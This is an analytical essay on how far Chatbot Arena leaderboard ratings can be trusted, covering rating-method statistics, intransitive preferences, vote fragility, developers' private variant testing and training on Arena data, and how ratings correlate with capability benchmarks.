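It is hard to decide what belongs in $b$. In the Manning edition of his book on RLHF, Lambert argues that style has value of its own, which is why a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. Llama 3's Instruct models scored very well on Arena, and Lambert says people generally credit their more entertaining personality. On this view, if RLHF makes models more fun to use, it has given people something they want.

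This reply is convincing for the open-ended writing and brainstorming that InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted, because tone is part of those tasks. Clear headings can help someone find the right step in instructions, and a reader who can't follow a correct explanation gets little from it.

Voters' preference for confidence and agreement is much harder to defend than their preference for humor or clear layout. One test is whether they would keep their choice after learning the relevant facts. Someone who preferred a joke or a clear layout probably would, but someone persuaded by an invented statistic wouldn't.

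Developers may be able to make a model sound less assertive without lowering its quality. Hosking and colleagues found that, at the same quality score, Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Llama 2 13B, which had been through RLHF. This is only preliminary evidence about RLHF, because the two models were built on different base models and all three researchers had ties to Cohere. But it does show that people can rate an answer highly even when it doesn't sound certain.

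Arena now also uses evidence other than votes. Its leaderboard for agents, which carry out tasks using tools, opened in June 2026 and includes signals such as whether users download the files a model produces or ask it to try again. These signals have their own flaws. Until 30 September, the leaderboard's steerability score gave models credit for fixing a mistake after a user pointed it out, but not for getting the task right the first time.

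## Can one number rank models that win in different ways?

Even if voters rewarded only useful answers, a single rating could mislead because it is an average over whatever Arena's visitors ask. This matters little when one model is better than another at nearly everything, but two models with different strengths can swap ranks when the requests change. Sometimes no ranking fits the votes.

### A cycle made from two kinds of prompt

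Suppose 60% of requests are for writing and 40% are for programming. The table shows how often the first-named model wins each battle.

| Battle | Writing | Programming | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 75% | 5% | 47% |
| B against C | 75% | 5% | 47% |
| A against C | 90% | 0.3% | 54% |

Within each kind of request, one number per model works perfectly. In writing, A is 191 points above B, and B is 191 points above C. In programming, the order is reversed, with gaps of 512 points. But over all requests, people prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C. These preferences are intransitive, forming a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors.

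With equal numbers of battles between each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit rates A at 1,003, B at 1,000 and C at 997. Any ranking of a cycle gets at least one pair wrong, but this one gets two wrong by putting A above B and B above C. A comes first only because its margin over C gives it slightly more total wins.

The ratings also make the three models look interchangeable, but a programmer who chose A over C would get the less popular answer almost every time. The same could happen with two groups of voters instead of two kinds of request.

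### The same answers with a different mix of requests

A cycle needs fairly special conditions. In this example, it exists only while writing makes up between about 55% and 64% of requests. Reversing the ranking is much easier:

| Share of writing requests | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,040 | 1,000 | 960 |
| 60% | 1,003 | 1,000 | 997 |
| 50% | 965 | 1,000 | 1,035 |

Between the first row and the last, C goes from 80 points behind A to 70 points ahead, even though the models' answers and the voters' preferences stay the same.

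Arena's mix of requests changed in May 2026, when it began counting votes from ordinary chats that had turned into battles. These requests are longer and harder, are more often about programming, and involve more instruction following. Arena counts only decisive votes from them, so they add no ties. It warned that scores might shift slightly as it added the votes collected since March.

The extra votes narrow the confidence intervals, but they also change what the ratings measure. Arena's corrections for position and shared organisation don't remove the effect of more programming requests. Perhaps they shouldn't, if people's ordinary chats are closer to what they use the models for, but a model that is good at programming could gain points that month without improving.

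### Do other rating methods help?

Some apparent failures of transitivity come from the rating method. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) simulated 1,000 battles between models with fixed win probabilities and shuffled the order of the battles. When one model won at least 60% of the time, online Elo gave stable ratings. When the models were nearly equal, their ratings kept crossing and stabilized only when averaged over about 100 shuffles.

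In another simulation, A had a 51% chance of beating B, B had a 75% chance of beating C, and A never met C. With $K$ at 1, Elo ranked B above A, 1,454 to 1,434, even after 100 shuffles. With $K$ at 16, it ranked A first, 1,460 to 1,453. B came out ahead at the lower setting because the ratings move slowly and B had been gaining points by beating C. A Bradley–Terry fit avoids this problem because it can match both observed win rates exactly. Boubdir and colleagues conclude that Elo doesn't guarantee transitivity, but the simulated models had a true order, so this failure isn't evidence about whether real models form cycles.

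Human judgements on 400 prompts showed similar instability. One version of the Dolly model beat another 51% to 49%, which is too close for any rating method to order the two reliably from that many prompts.

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compared four ranking methods on real votes: Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko extends Elo by tracking the uncertainty of each rating. In the Markov chain method, imaginary walkers move between models at random, usually towards the winner of a battle, and models with more visits rank higher.

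The researchers used 244,978 Arena battles among 57 models and 2,858 comparisons from a tool called SLAM, which were spread more evenly among 11 models. They looked at every trio in which one model beat another and that model beat a third, and checked whether the ranking put the three in that order. They also held back a quarter of the data and scored how well each method predicted the number of wins, with 1 being perfect.

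| Method | Order kept, Arena | Order kept, SLAM | Prediction, Arena | Prediction, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Bradley–Terry kept the order most often but still broke it in nearly a quarter of the Arena trios. These breaks don't prove that the cycles are real, because the Arena data averaged only about 150 battles per pair, so a narrow majority in one pair may be luck. A statistical test also found no significant inconsistency in either dataset.

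Daynauth and colleagues recommend Glicko for large datasets in which some models have far more battles than others, and Bradley–Terry for most other cases. They advise against Elo, although it predicts well on Arena, because its results depend heavily on $K$ and didn't settle even after 1,000 shuffles. This contradicts Boubdir and colleagues' advice that about 100 shuffles are enough.

The researchers say Bradley–Terry's prediction score on Arena is lower partly because it overestimates strong models such as GPT-4 Turbo. This is odd, because a Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each model's total score on the data used to fit it. A difference in how they counted ties might explain part of the result.

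*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) keeps one average strength per model but adds parameters for how particular pairs behave. An older method treats a battle as a tie when the difference a voter perceives is below some threshold. With a single threshold for all pairs, the errors in fitting Arena's ties exceeded 10%. Letting the threshold vary between pairs reduced those errors about a hundredfold and improved the fit to wins and losses by a similar amount.

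Ameli and colleagues also allowed the performances of two models to be correlated. The chance that model $i$ beats model $j$, leaving out ties, becomes

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mu_i-\mu_j)/\sqrt{s_{ij}}}}, \qquad s_{ij} = \sigma_{ii}+\sigma_{jj}-2\sigma_{ij}$$

where $\mu_i$ is a model's average strength, $\sigma_{ii}$ is how much its performance varies, and $\sigma_{ij}$ is how far the two models' performances rise and fall together. If $\sqrt{s_{ij}}$ is 1, a gap of 1 in average strength means a 73% chance of winning. If it is ½, the same gap means 88%, and if it is 2, only 62%.

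This helps show which models behave alike, but it can't represent the cycle among A, B and C, because the model with the higher average strength is always the favourite, whatever the value of $s_{ij}$.

### How two votes can change first place

A ranking can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the ratings to check whether the ranking changed. The table shows how many removals were enough to change which model ranked first.

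| Data | Votes removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human voters | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the first case, the top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. The second-ranked one had lost one battle to Vicuna 13B, ranked 43rd, and one to StripedHyena Nous 7B, ranked 45th. Removing those two losses moved it to first place.

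Such upsets have a large effect because a vote moves the ratings roughly in proportion to how surprising it is. A loss to an equally rated opponent is 0.5 below the model's expected score, while a loss to an opponent rated 400 points lower is 0.91 below it.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six models, and the same study found that rankings are harder to change when the gaps between models are larger.

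A narrow confidence interval does not rule out this kind of fragility. The interval describes how much a rating would vary between random samples of votes, while Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would disrupt the ranking most. When they removed 1% of the human votes at random, hundreds of times as many as the two they had chosen, the same model stayed first in 77 of 100 trials.

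A statistically significant lead can depend on a small share of the votes, and the more votes there are, the smaller that share can be. Suppose A beats B in 5,100 of 10,000 battles. That is two standard errors above an even split, just enough to pass the usual test, but removing 201 of A's wins, about 2% of the votes, would put B ahead. With a million battles, a lead of two standard errors is 501,000 to 499,000, and removing 2,001 of A's wins, about 0.2% of the votes, would reverse it.

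The problem remains even though Arena uses intervals in its rankings. When Huang and colleagues ranked the models by whether their intervals overlapped, removing 29 of the 57,477 votes still changed which models tied for first.

This is a good reason to ignore which model is first when the top models are nearly level. It is a much weaker objection to the ratings themselves, because removing two votes hardly changes them, and those exact two are very unlikely to be removed by chance.

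### Duplicate models and repeated prompts

Adding a copy of a model can change the order of the others. Suppose someone enters B from the earlier example twice under different names, with writing still at 60% of requests and each pair of models battling equally often. B is the harder opponent for A and the easier one for C, so facing it twice lowers A's rating and raises C's. The ratings of A, B and C change from 1,003, 1,000 and 997 to 997, 1,000 and 1,003, which reverses the ranking.

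If the Bradley–Terry model were exactly right, the copy would make no difference. Because Bradley–Terry is only an approximation, a language model's rating depends partly on its opponents. Many opponents on the text leaderboard are closely related, such as versions of the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls a rating method clone-invariant if adding a copy of a model or a prompt leaves every other rating unchanged. Elo isn't clone-invariant, so on an open site someone could raise a model's rating by submitting many similar prompts that suit it.

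In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) tested how repeated prompts affect the rankings of 17 models. They started with 500 prompts from the Arena-Hard benchmark and added copies of the ones Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly on. With 250 copies added, the model's Elo ranking had fallen far. Under their own clone-invariant ratings, it stayed first even with 500 copies.

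Their method treats evaluation as a game. One player picks a model, another picks a rival to beat it, and a third picks prompts that separate the two. The ratings come from an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Extra copies of a prompt give the third player no new options, so they don't change the ratings.

Liu and colleagues also simulated developers who repeatedly release whichever new model would get the highest rating. With Elo, the models increasingly specialised in the skills that the original prompts tested most, while with equilibrium ratings they improved across a wider range of skills. The simulation was simple and treated skills as independent, so it only shows that Elo can create an incentive to specialise.

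The method needs a result for every pair of models on every prompt. For this fairly small test, Liu and colleagues collected 544,000 judgements, eight for each pair on each prompt. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge and warn that it may have favoured its own answers. Such games can also have many equilibria, a problem that *Deviation Ratings* addresses. Marris and colleagues designed their ratings to be the same whichever suitable equilibrium one uses.

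Clone invariance for prompts also has a drawback. If a thousand people ask for help with a cover letter, their requests are nearly duplicates, but they are evidence that many people need this kind of help. Ignoring the repetition makes sense for testing a model's range of skills, but not for finding the model that would satisfy the most users.

### Ratings by topic and by prompt

The most direct way to handle a changing mix of requests is to rank models separately on each kind. In November 2025, Arena added leaderboards for eight groups of occupations and one for expert-level prompts. The expert-level prompts made up 5.5% of all prompts, compared with about a third for Arena's older "hard" category, and Arena reports that they separate models more sharply.

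Ranking models in a narrow category requires collecting a lot of votes. For example, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that only 0.6% of requests involved SQL, a language for querying databases. A stable SQL ranking would take 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts, which means collecting around a million votes overall.

Their alternative is to train language models to predict the ratings. They used models with up to 7 billion parameters and as many as 1.5 million Arena votes. The trained model takes a prompt and outputs a Bradley–Terry strength for each of 130 models, without using those models' answers. To rank models for a particular user or company, the method combines the predictions for that user's or company's prompts. In two test categories, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to one based on actual votes.

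On 41,507 new votes, the ordinary leaderboard's predictions were better than giving every outcome the same probability, and these predictions improved on the leaderboard's by several times as much. The overall ratings therefore miss most of what can be predicted about a vote from the prompt and the names of the two models.

Frick and colleagues also used the method to send each prompt to the model most likely to win. In January 2025, their best system reached first place on Arena with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best single model available to it. The largest version, with 7 billion parameters, often sent mathematics prompts to OpenAI's o1 and creative writing prompts to an experimental Gemini model. On LiveBench, a test with checkable answers, that version also scored higher than any single model available to it. This suggests that the votes reflect some real differences in the models'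 skill across topics.

The drawback is that a predicted rating is an estimate rather than a count of votes, and for an unusual prompt it may rest on few similar examples. The method also needs votes on a new model and further training before it can rate that model. It still assumes that each model has a single strength on each prompt, and it is trained on votes from the same people as the ordinary leaderboard.

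### Ratings by group of voters

Different voters can also produce different rankings. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduces HUMAINE, a leaderboard that records its voters' demographics. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political affiliation and 1.3 for ethnicity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older voters and ranked first among them in both regions studied. Voters aged 55 and over also declared ties more often than those aged 18 to 34 (12.5% against 9.7%).

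Some of these differences would appear even if all groups had the same tastes, because each group's ranking rests on fewer votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analysed HUMAINE votes on 15 models, and the smallest ethnic group cast only 1,392. If those votes were spread evenly, each model would appear in about 186, and the 95% interval for its rating would extend roughly 50 points either way, which is more than the gap between many models on Arena's text leaderboard.

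A stratified sample, which recruits a planned number of people from each group, reduces this problem and lets researchers weight the results to match a country's population. It costs more than an open website and usually collects far fewer votes. HUMAINE has about 174,000, while Arena's text leaderboard has more than 9 million. Researchers also have to decide which groups matter and how much to weight each one.

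Another option is not to produce a ranking. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* found substantial disagreement between groups in Arena's votes about which of two models is better, and it builds on an idea from voting theory called a maximal lottery. The lottery gives each model a probability, chosen so that no single model would be expected to beat a model drawn at random from the lottery. For the cycle among A, B and C, the probabilities are about 30%, 41% and 30%. This doesn't identify a best model, so a company that needs to choose one would still have to find out whether its users mostly write or program.

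## Can a developer raise its rating without a more capable model?

A developer can raise its rating by tuning a model to voters' tastes, by testing many versions and releasing the one voters like best, or by training on the kinds of requests Arena's visitors make. Any of these might produce a more capable model, but a rating can rise without that. Much of the evidence comes from a dispute in spring 2025 between Arena and researchers, several of them from Cohere, a company whose models compete on the leaderboard.

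### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1,417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. People couldn't download that version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the released version ranked 32nd when Arena added it a few days later.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Meta said in small print that it had optimised the experimental version for conversation. In more than 2,000 battles that Arena published, the model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the rules didn't specifically forbid customised versions, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* concedes, and Meta had put "Experimental" in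 the model's name.

The thirty-place gap may overstate the difference, because the models in between were often separated by only a few points. Style control moved the experimental version from second place to fifth, so length and formatting probably explain only part of its advantage. The released version was reasonably capable. It ranked 15th of 101 models at the time of its release on Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from many benchmarks. That ranking doesn't cover the experimental version, so it can't show how capable the experimental version was by comparison. The episode does show that a developer can advertise the rating of one version of a model while releasing another that voters rate very differently.

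### Twenty-seven private variants

Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and sends them the results privately. A developer can then publish the model that did best and say nothing about the others. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena before it released Llama 4.

To find these models, the researchers ran a script that asked each pair of models who they were and who had trained them, collecting 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. Besides Meta's 27, they found 10 private models from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43. The method is approximate because models can misreport their origins. Some of Arena's experimental models, which pass requests on to other companies' models, identified themselves as ChatGPT.

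Singh and colleagues called this an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its policy had been public since 1 March 2024, and the version LMSYS published that day does describe anonymous tests with private results. But in the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the rules hadn't been clear about this.

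Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere's tests are weak evidence of equal treatment, though, because according to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had never tested a private variant before and did so then to study the system. They found no private models from academic labs. Permission to test many variants is of little use to a lab that doesn't know about it or has only one model to submit.

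### What choosing the best of many does to a rating

Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of a model. Each copy's measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, because each one faces a different sample of votes. If the developer keeps only the highest rating, it will usually keep one with a lucky error. For $N$ copies with normally distributed errors and a standard error of $\sigma$, the winner's rating is too high by an average of

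$$c_N\,\sigma$$

where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The table uses a standard error of 5 points.

| Identical variants tested | $c_N$ | Average error in the best rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 points |

Arena's own simulation, with 50 variants and 3,000 votes, also gave about 11 points. Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points for 50 identical variants because they calculate a slightly larger standard error for 3,000 votes, 6.3 points, and replace $c_N$ with an upper bound, $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. With the exact value of $c_N$, their estimate would be 14 points, which is close to Arena's.

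New votes shrink the error, because luck in the old votes doesn't affect the new ones. If luck raises a model's rating by 10 points over its first 3,000 votes and the model then receives 27,000 more, the expected error in the combined rating is about 1 point.

The researchers also tried this on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was statistical noise. Each interval extended about 21 points either way, so two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer that could publish only the higher rating would still benefit from the noise until more votes came in.

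Real variants differ from each other. Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of Aya Vision 32B, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks, which received ratings of 1,059 and 1,097. A 38-point gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce with so few votes, so voters probably did prefer the higher-rated version.

Real differences between variants change the calculation. If the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the best of $N$ appears to lead the average variant by $c_N\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$. On average, a fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real. For 27 variants, again with a standard error of 5:

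| Spread of true ratings, $\tau$ | Apparent lead | Real lead | Error that new votes remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 20 | 41 | 39 | 2 |

When variants differ substantially, nearly all of the advantage comes from voters liking the chosen variant more, so it will last however many votes Arena collects.

This explains most of the disagreement about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, which requires the measured ratings to have a total spread of about 27 points. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's objections, adds that the simulation combined random error with real differences between models, and that helping developers choose the best model is part of a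 benchmark's purpose.

The arithmetic shows that both sides are right about the statistics. As Arena says, luck adds only about 10 points, and new votes remove it. But a developer with many attempts can still gain a lasting lead over an equally good developer with only one, as Singh and colleagues say. The size of Meta's lead is unknown because the researchers had no access to the private variants' ratings.

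Whether the lead is deserved depends on why voters prefer a variant. The Decoder reports that Arena's team sees it as a good thing if testing helps developers optimise for the preferences of millions of people. That is reasonable when voters prefer a variant because it is more useful. But variants that share a base model and differ only in their final tuning may differ more in style than in knowledge.

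For example, suppose 27 variants have a standard deviation of 5 rating points in usefulness and 15 in extra appeal, such as a friendlier tone, and the two are unrelated. On average, the variant that wins the private test will have a real lead of about 30 points over the average variant. Only 3 of those points will come from usefulness, so even a developer that chooses honestly using accurate ratings will mostly be selecting for extra appeal.

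### Who receives the data

Testing on Arena also gives developers data. When a model runs on its developer's own servers, the developer receives every request that Arena sends to the model. Developers whose models run elsewhere could ask for only 20% of the data from their models' battles. A developer that tests more variants receives more requests. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

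Singh and colleagues estimated how much of Arena's data different groups had received from the number of battles their models had appeared in. They separated models with permissive open-source licences from "open-weight" models, which people can download under more restrictive terms.

| Group | Estimated share of the data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
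| 41 open-source models | 8.9% |

Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models because the figure left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Arena counted 40.9% for open models of both kinds. The two open groups in the table add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on the amount and differ mainly over which models to call open.

The study covered 243 models. If the other 119 were all proprietary, they received about two thirds more data per model, on average, than the open models. That is a clear advantage, but much smaller than the gap in another comparison by Singh and colleagues. There, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 68 times as much data as a group of leading academic and non-profit labs, which had few models on the site.

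Part of the imbalance came from how often Arena showed each model. The researchers found that one OpenAI model and one Google model each appeared in about 34% of sampled battles on their busiest day, while no model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI exceeded about 3%. These figures exaggerate the difference because they are maximums from small daily samples. They also have the same best-of-$N$ problem, since a company with many models has more chances of a high maximum.

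Still, Arena did show some models more often than others. Under the rules that LMArena (2025) published that May, a new model appeared five times as often as an ordinary one until it had 3,000 votes, and the top ten models appeared three times as often. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. Its reweighting is meant to keep this from distorting the ratings, but it does not make access to data more equal.

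Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. The proportion was 88–89% for open models and 80% for proprietary ones. This affects ratings as well as data, because if visitors begin asking for more help with programming, a retired model that is good at it can't win the new votes that would raise its rating. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all four. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly and said it would record them in a public list from June 2025.

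### Training on Arena's requests

A developer with one month's Arena requests already has some of the next month's, because visitors repeat themselves. This makes it easier to train for Arena, even though its requests change constantly, unlike those of a fixed exam. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn requests that Arena had sent to Cohere's models. Removing duplicates within each month eliminated an average of 20% of them. Of the requests from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

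To test whether training on Arena data helps, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter base model. Training differed only in the share of examples that came from Arena battles. The other examples came from a private Cohere collection covering instructions, several languages, mathematics and programming. The researchers compared each model with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

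| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9 |

Singh and colleagues report that the win rate more than doubled, a 112% improvement, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. They conclude that the model improved on Arena but not in general.

Arena replied that this wasn't a result on Arena, since Arena-Hard is a fixed test with a model judge and no human votes. The objection is fair, and the size of the effect is another reason for caution. Going from 23.5% to 49.9% against the same opponent would be a gain of about 200 points on Arena's rating scale, while the largest gain from extra preference training among the four pairs of open models compared earlier was 44 points. One small experiment with a model judge is not good evidence that human voters would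 respond as strongly.

The flat MMLU scores are also weaker evidence of overfitting than they seem, because fine-tuning often changes MMLU scores very little even when it makes a model much more helpful. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on a similar amount of good conversational data from another source, so some of the gain may have come from practice with ordinary users' requests in general rather than with Arena's in particular. The experiment shows that a developer can make a judge favor its model much more without improving the model's MMLU scores, and that data from Arena can help.

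A developer can also use the data without training on it directly. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer could adjust its training mixture to match what visitors ask, or generate new examples in the same style. Either would be hard to detect by comparing only the finished models.

### What the rules require now

Arena soon changed its rules. From May 2025, if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, Arena would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. Since 18 September 2025, Arena has labelled any model that its developer tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it has enough votes from after its release. Waiting for new votes corrects for luck in the private tests, but developers who test many variants keep the lasting advantage of having more to choose from.

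Other rules address what happened with Maverick. Arena's April 2026 policy lets a developer list a model shortly before its public release, but only after the developer confirms in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can be tested again. The latest version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule and requires the model to be generally available worldwide within two weeks.

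These rules tie a rating to a product that people can use, but they don't stop a developer from tuning that product for votes. If Meta had offered its experimental chat version to the public as a separate model, the current rules would allow it on the leaderboard.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the results of every private test, forbid developers to withdraw them, and set a strict limit on variants, such as three at a time. Arena's policy still allows several variants, keeps their results private and lets developers withdraw them. According to Arena's FAQ, a code-named model's score reaches the leaderboard only if the model meets both Arena's rules and the company's own criteria for release. As a result, someone looking at a rating in 2026 can't tell whether the developer chose that model from two variants or thirty.

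Private tests of unreleased models can also make up as many as 80% of the site's battles, because only 20% have to be between two public models.

### Dishonest votes

Some people may vote for a model because they want it to win, regardless of its answers. Singh and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 which found that leaderboards like Arena are vulnerable to this. Voters could sometimes identify the model behind an answer even though its name was hidden, and a fairly cheap campaign could raise a model's rank. The studies show that manipulation is possible, but they are not evidence that any developer has done it, and Singh and colleagues did not investigate whether any had.

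Arena's 2025 policy lists several protections: bot-blocking software, daily limits on votes from one internet address, checks for malicious users, and a delay before publishing results so staff can investigate anything suspicious. Arena added its filter for arbitrary voting in September 2025. In January 2026 it began applying all its vote filters more consistently and reported that the rankings hardly changed.

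That is mildly reassuring, since it suggests the votes these filters catch had not been distorting the ranking much. It is little evidence about dishonest votes that resemble ordinary ones, which independent researchers could look for if they had the full record. In May 2025, LMArena said it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from that July, but its latest policy mentions releasing only a fraction of the platform's data.

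### Arena's paying customers

Arena now earns money from some of the companies whose models it ranks. In September 2025 it introduced AI Evaluations, a paid service that gives AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that by June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times that of the previous December. This figure projects recent income over a full year, and Arena's chief executive acknowledged that the income depends on how much customers use the service, so it isn't guaranteed to continue.

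This creates a conflict of interest like that of a credit-rating agency paid by the companies it rates. A customer might hope for a better rating or ask Arena to hide a bad one. Arena answered the earlier charge of favouritism by saying that it applies the same public policy to every developer. It had no paid service then, but its current policy does offer some protection. Arena says that once it begins testing a public model, it can't pause or stop the test and will publish the score when the test is complete. Voters also don't know which models they are judging, so they can't favour Arena's customers.

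Arena has a commercial reason to keep to these rules, since companies would soon have little use for a rating they could buy. The harder problem is that, even if Arena follows them, a company that pays for detailed analysis of users' reactions can use it to fix real weaknesses or to find out what wins votes, and either could raise its rating.

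## How closely do ratings follow capability measured in other ways?

Arena ratings usually rank two chat models correctly when one is far more capable than the other. They are much less reliable when the models are close in capability, and a few prominent models from 2025 and 2026 rank well below what their results on capability tests would suggest.

### Agreement across the whole field

LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)* (2023) listed Arena ratings next to scores on the benchmarks MMLU and MT-Bench. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, while MT-Bench has 80 questions with follow-ups and uses GPT-4 to grade the answers.

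A rank correlation measures how well two such lists agree. It is 1 if both put the models in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For $n$ models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a model's places in the two lists. In the 2023 table, the rank correlation between Arena rating and MT-Bench score is 0.97 across 20 models. Between Arena rating and MMLU score it is 0.80, across the 19 models that had both.

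The MT-Bench figure is weaker evidence about capability than it looks. Arena's developers designed MT-Bench to reflect human preferences and based its topics on what Arena's users asked, so the two rankings should agree. MMLU is a more independent check. The largest gap between the MMLU and Arena rankings was for LLaMA 13B, which came 11th of 19 on MMLU and last on Arena. LLaMA 13B was a base model that often failed to answer the request, and leaving it out raises the correlation between MMLU scores and Arena ratings to 0.86.

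For recent models, a broader measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Across 33 models released between January 2025 and June 2026, the rank correlation between Epoch AI's scores and Arena's text ranks of 22 November 2026 is 0.80. (Where Arena lists a model at two effort settings, this uses the higher one.)

Arena's text ranks agree with the index about as well as one capability benchmark typically agrees with another. Epoch AI compared 17 capability benchmarks with one another and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The comparison slightly favors Arena, because an index averages out the quirks of individual tests and is therefore easier to correlate with.

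The passage of time also raises all these correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks that span long periods correlate more strongly than they would on current models alone. A forum post, *What is LMArena actually measuring*, gives a formula that predicts a model's Arena rating from its release date, adding about 159 points a year. The formula predicts 1,406 for GPT-5, whose actual ratings at the time were 1,430 for the chat version and 1,442 at high effort. If release date alone can predict a rating to within 36 points, ratings and test scores could correlate strongly even if they measured different things that both improve over time.

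### Why agreement weakens among close rivals

Suppose twelve invented models fall into three groups, and voters and a capability test agree about which group each model belongs to.

| Group | Order on the test | Order in the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | A, B, C, D | C, A, D, B |
| Middle | E, F, G, H | G, E, H, F |
| Weakest | I, J, K, L | K, I, L, J |

No model's rank by rating differs from its rank by capability by more than two places, and the rank correlation over all twelve models is 0.90. The correlation falls to zero within each group, an effect statisticians call range restriction. The high overall figure comes entirely from comparisons between groups, which don't help someone choosing between A, B, C and D.

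*Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) measures how consistently language models pick the same winner when judging contests between other models. This consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with the judges' own Arena ratings. Within the low, medium and high-performing clusters, the correlations were 0.74, 0.76 and 0.12. Consistency isn't a direct test of capability, but the overall correlation would have misled anyone who relied on it to choose among the best models.

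The 33 models with ECI scores show a less tidy pattern when divided into three groups of eleven by their Arena rank:

| Arena text rank | Rank correlation with ECI |
|---|---|
| 6th to 79th | 0.85 |
| 86th to 135th | 0.23 |
| 152nd to 247th | 0.13 |

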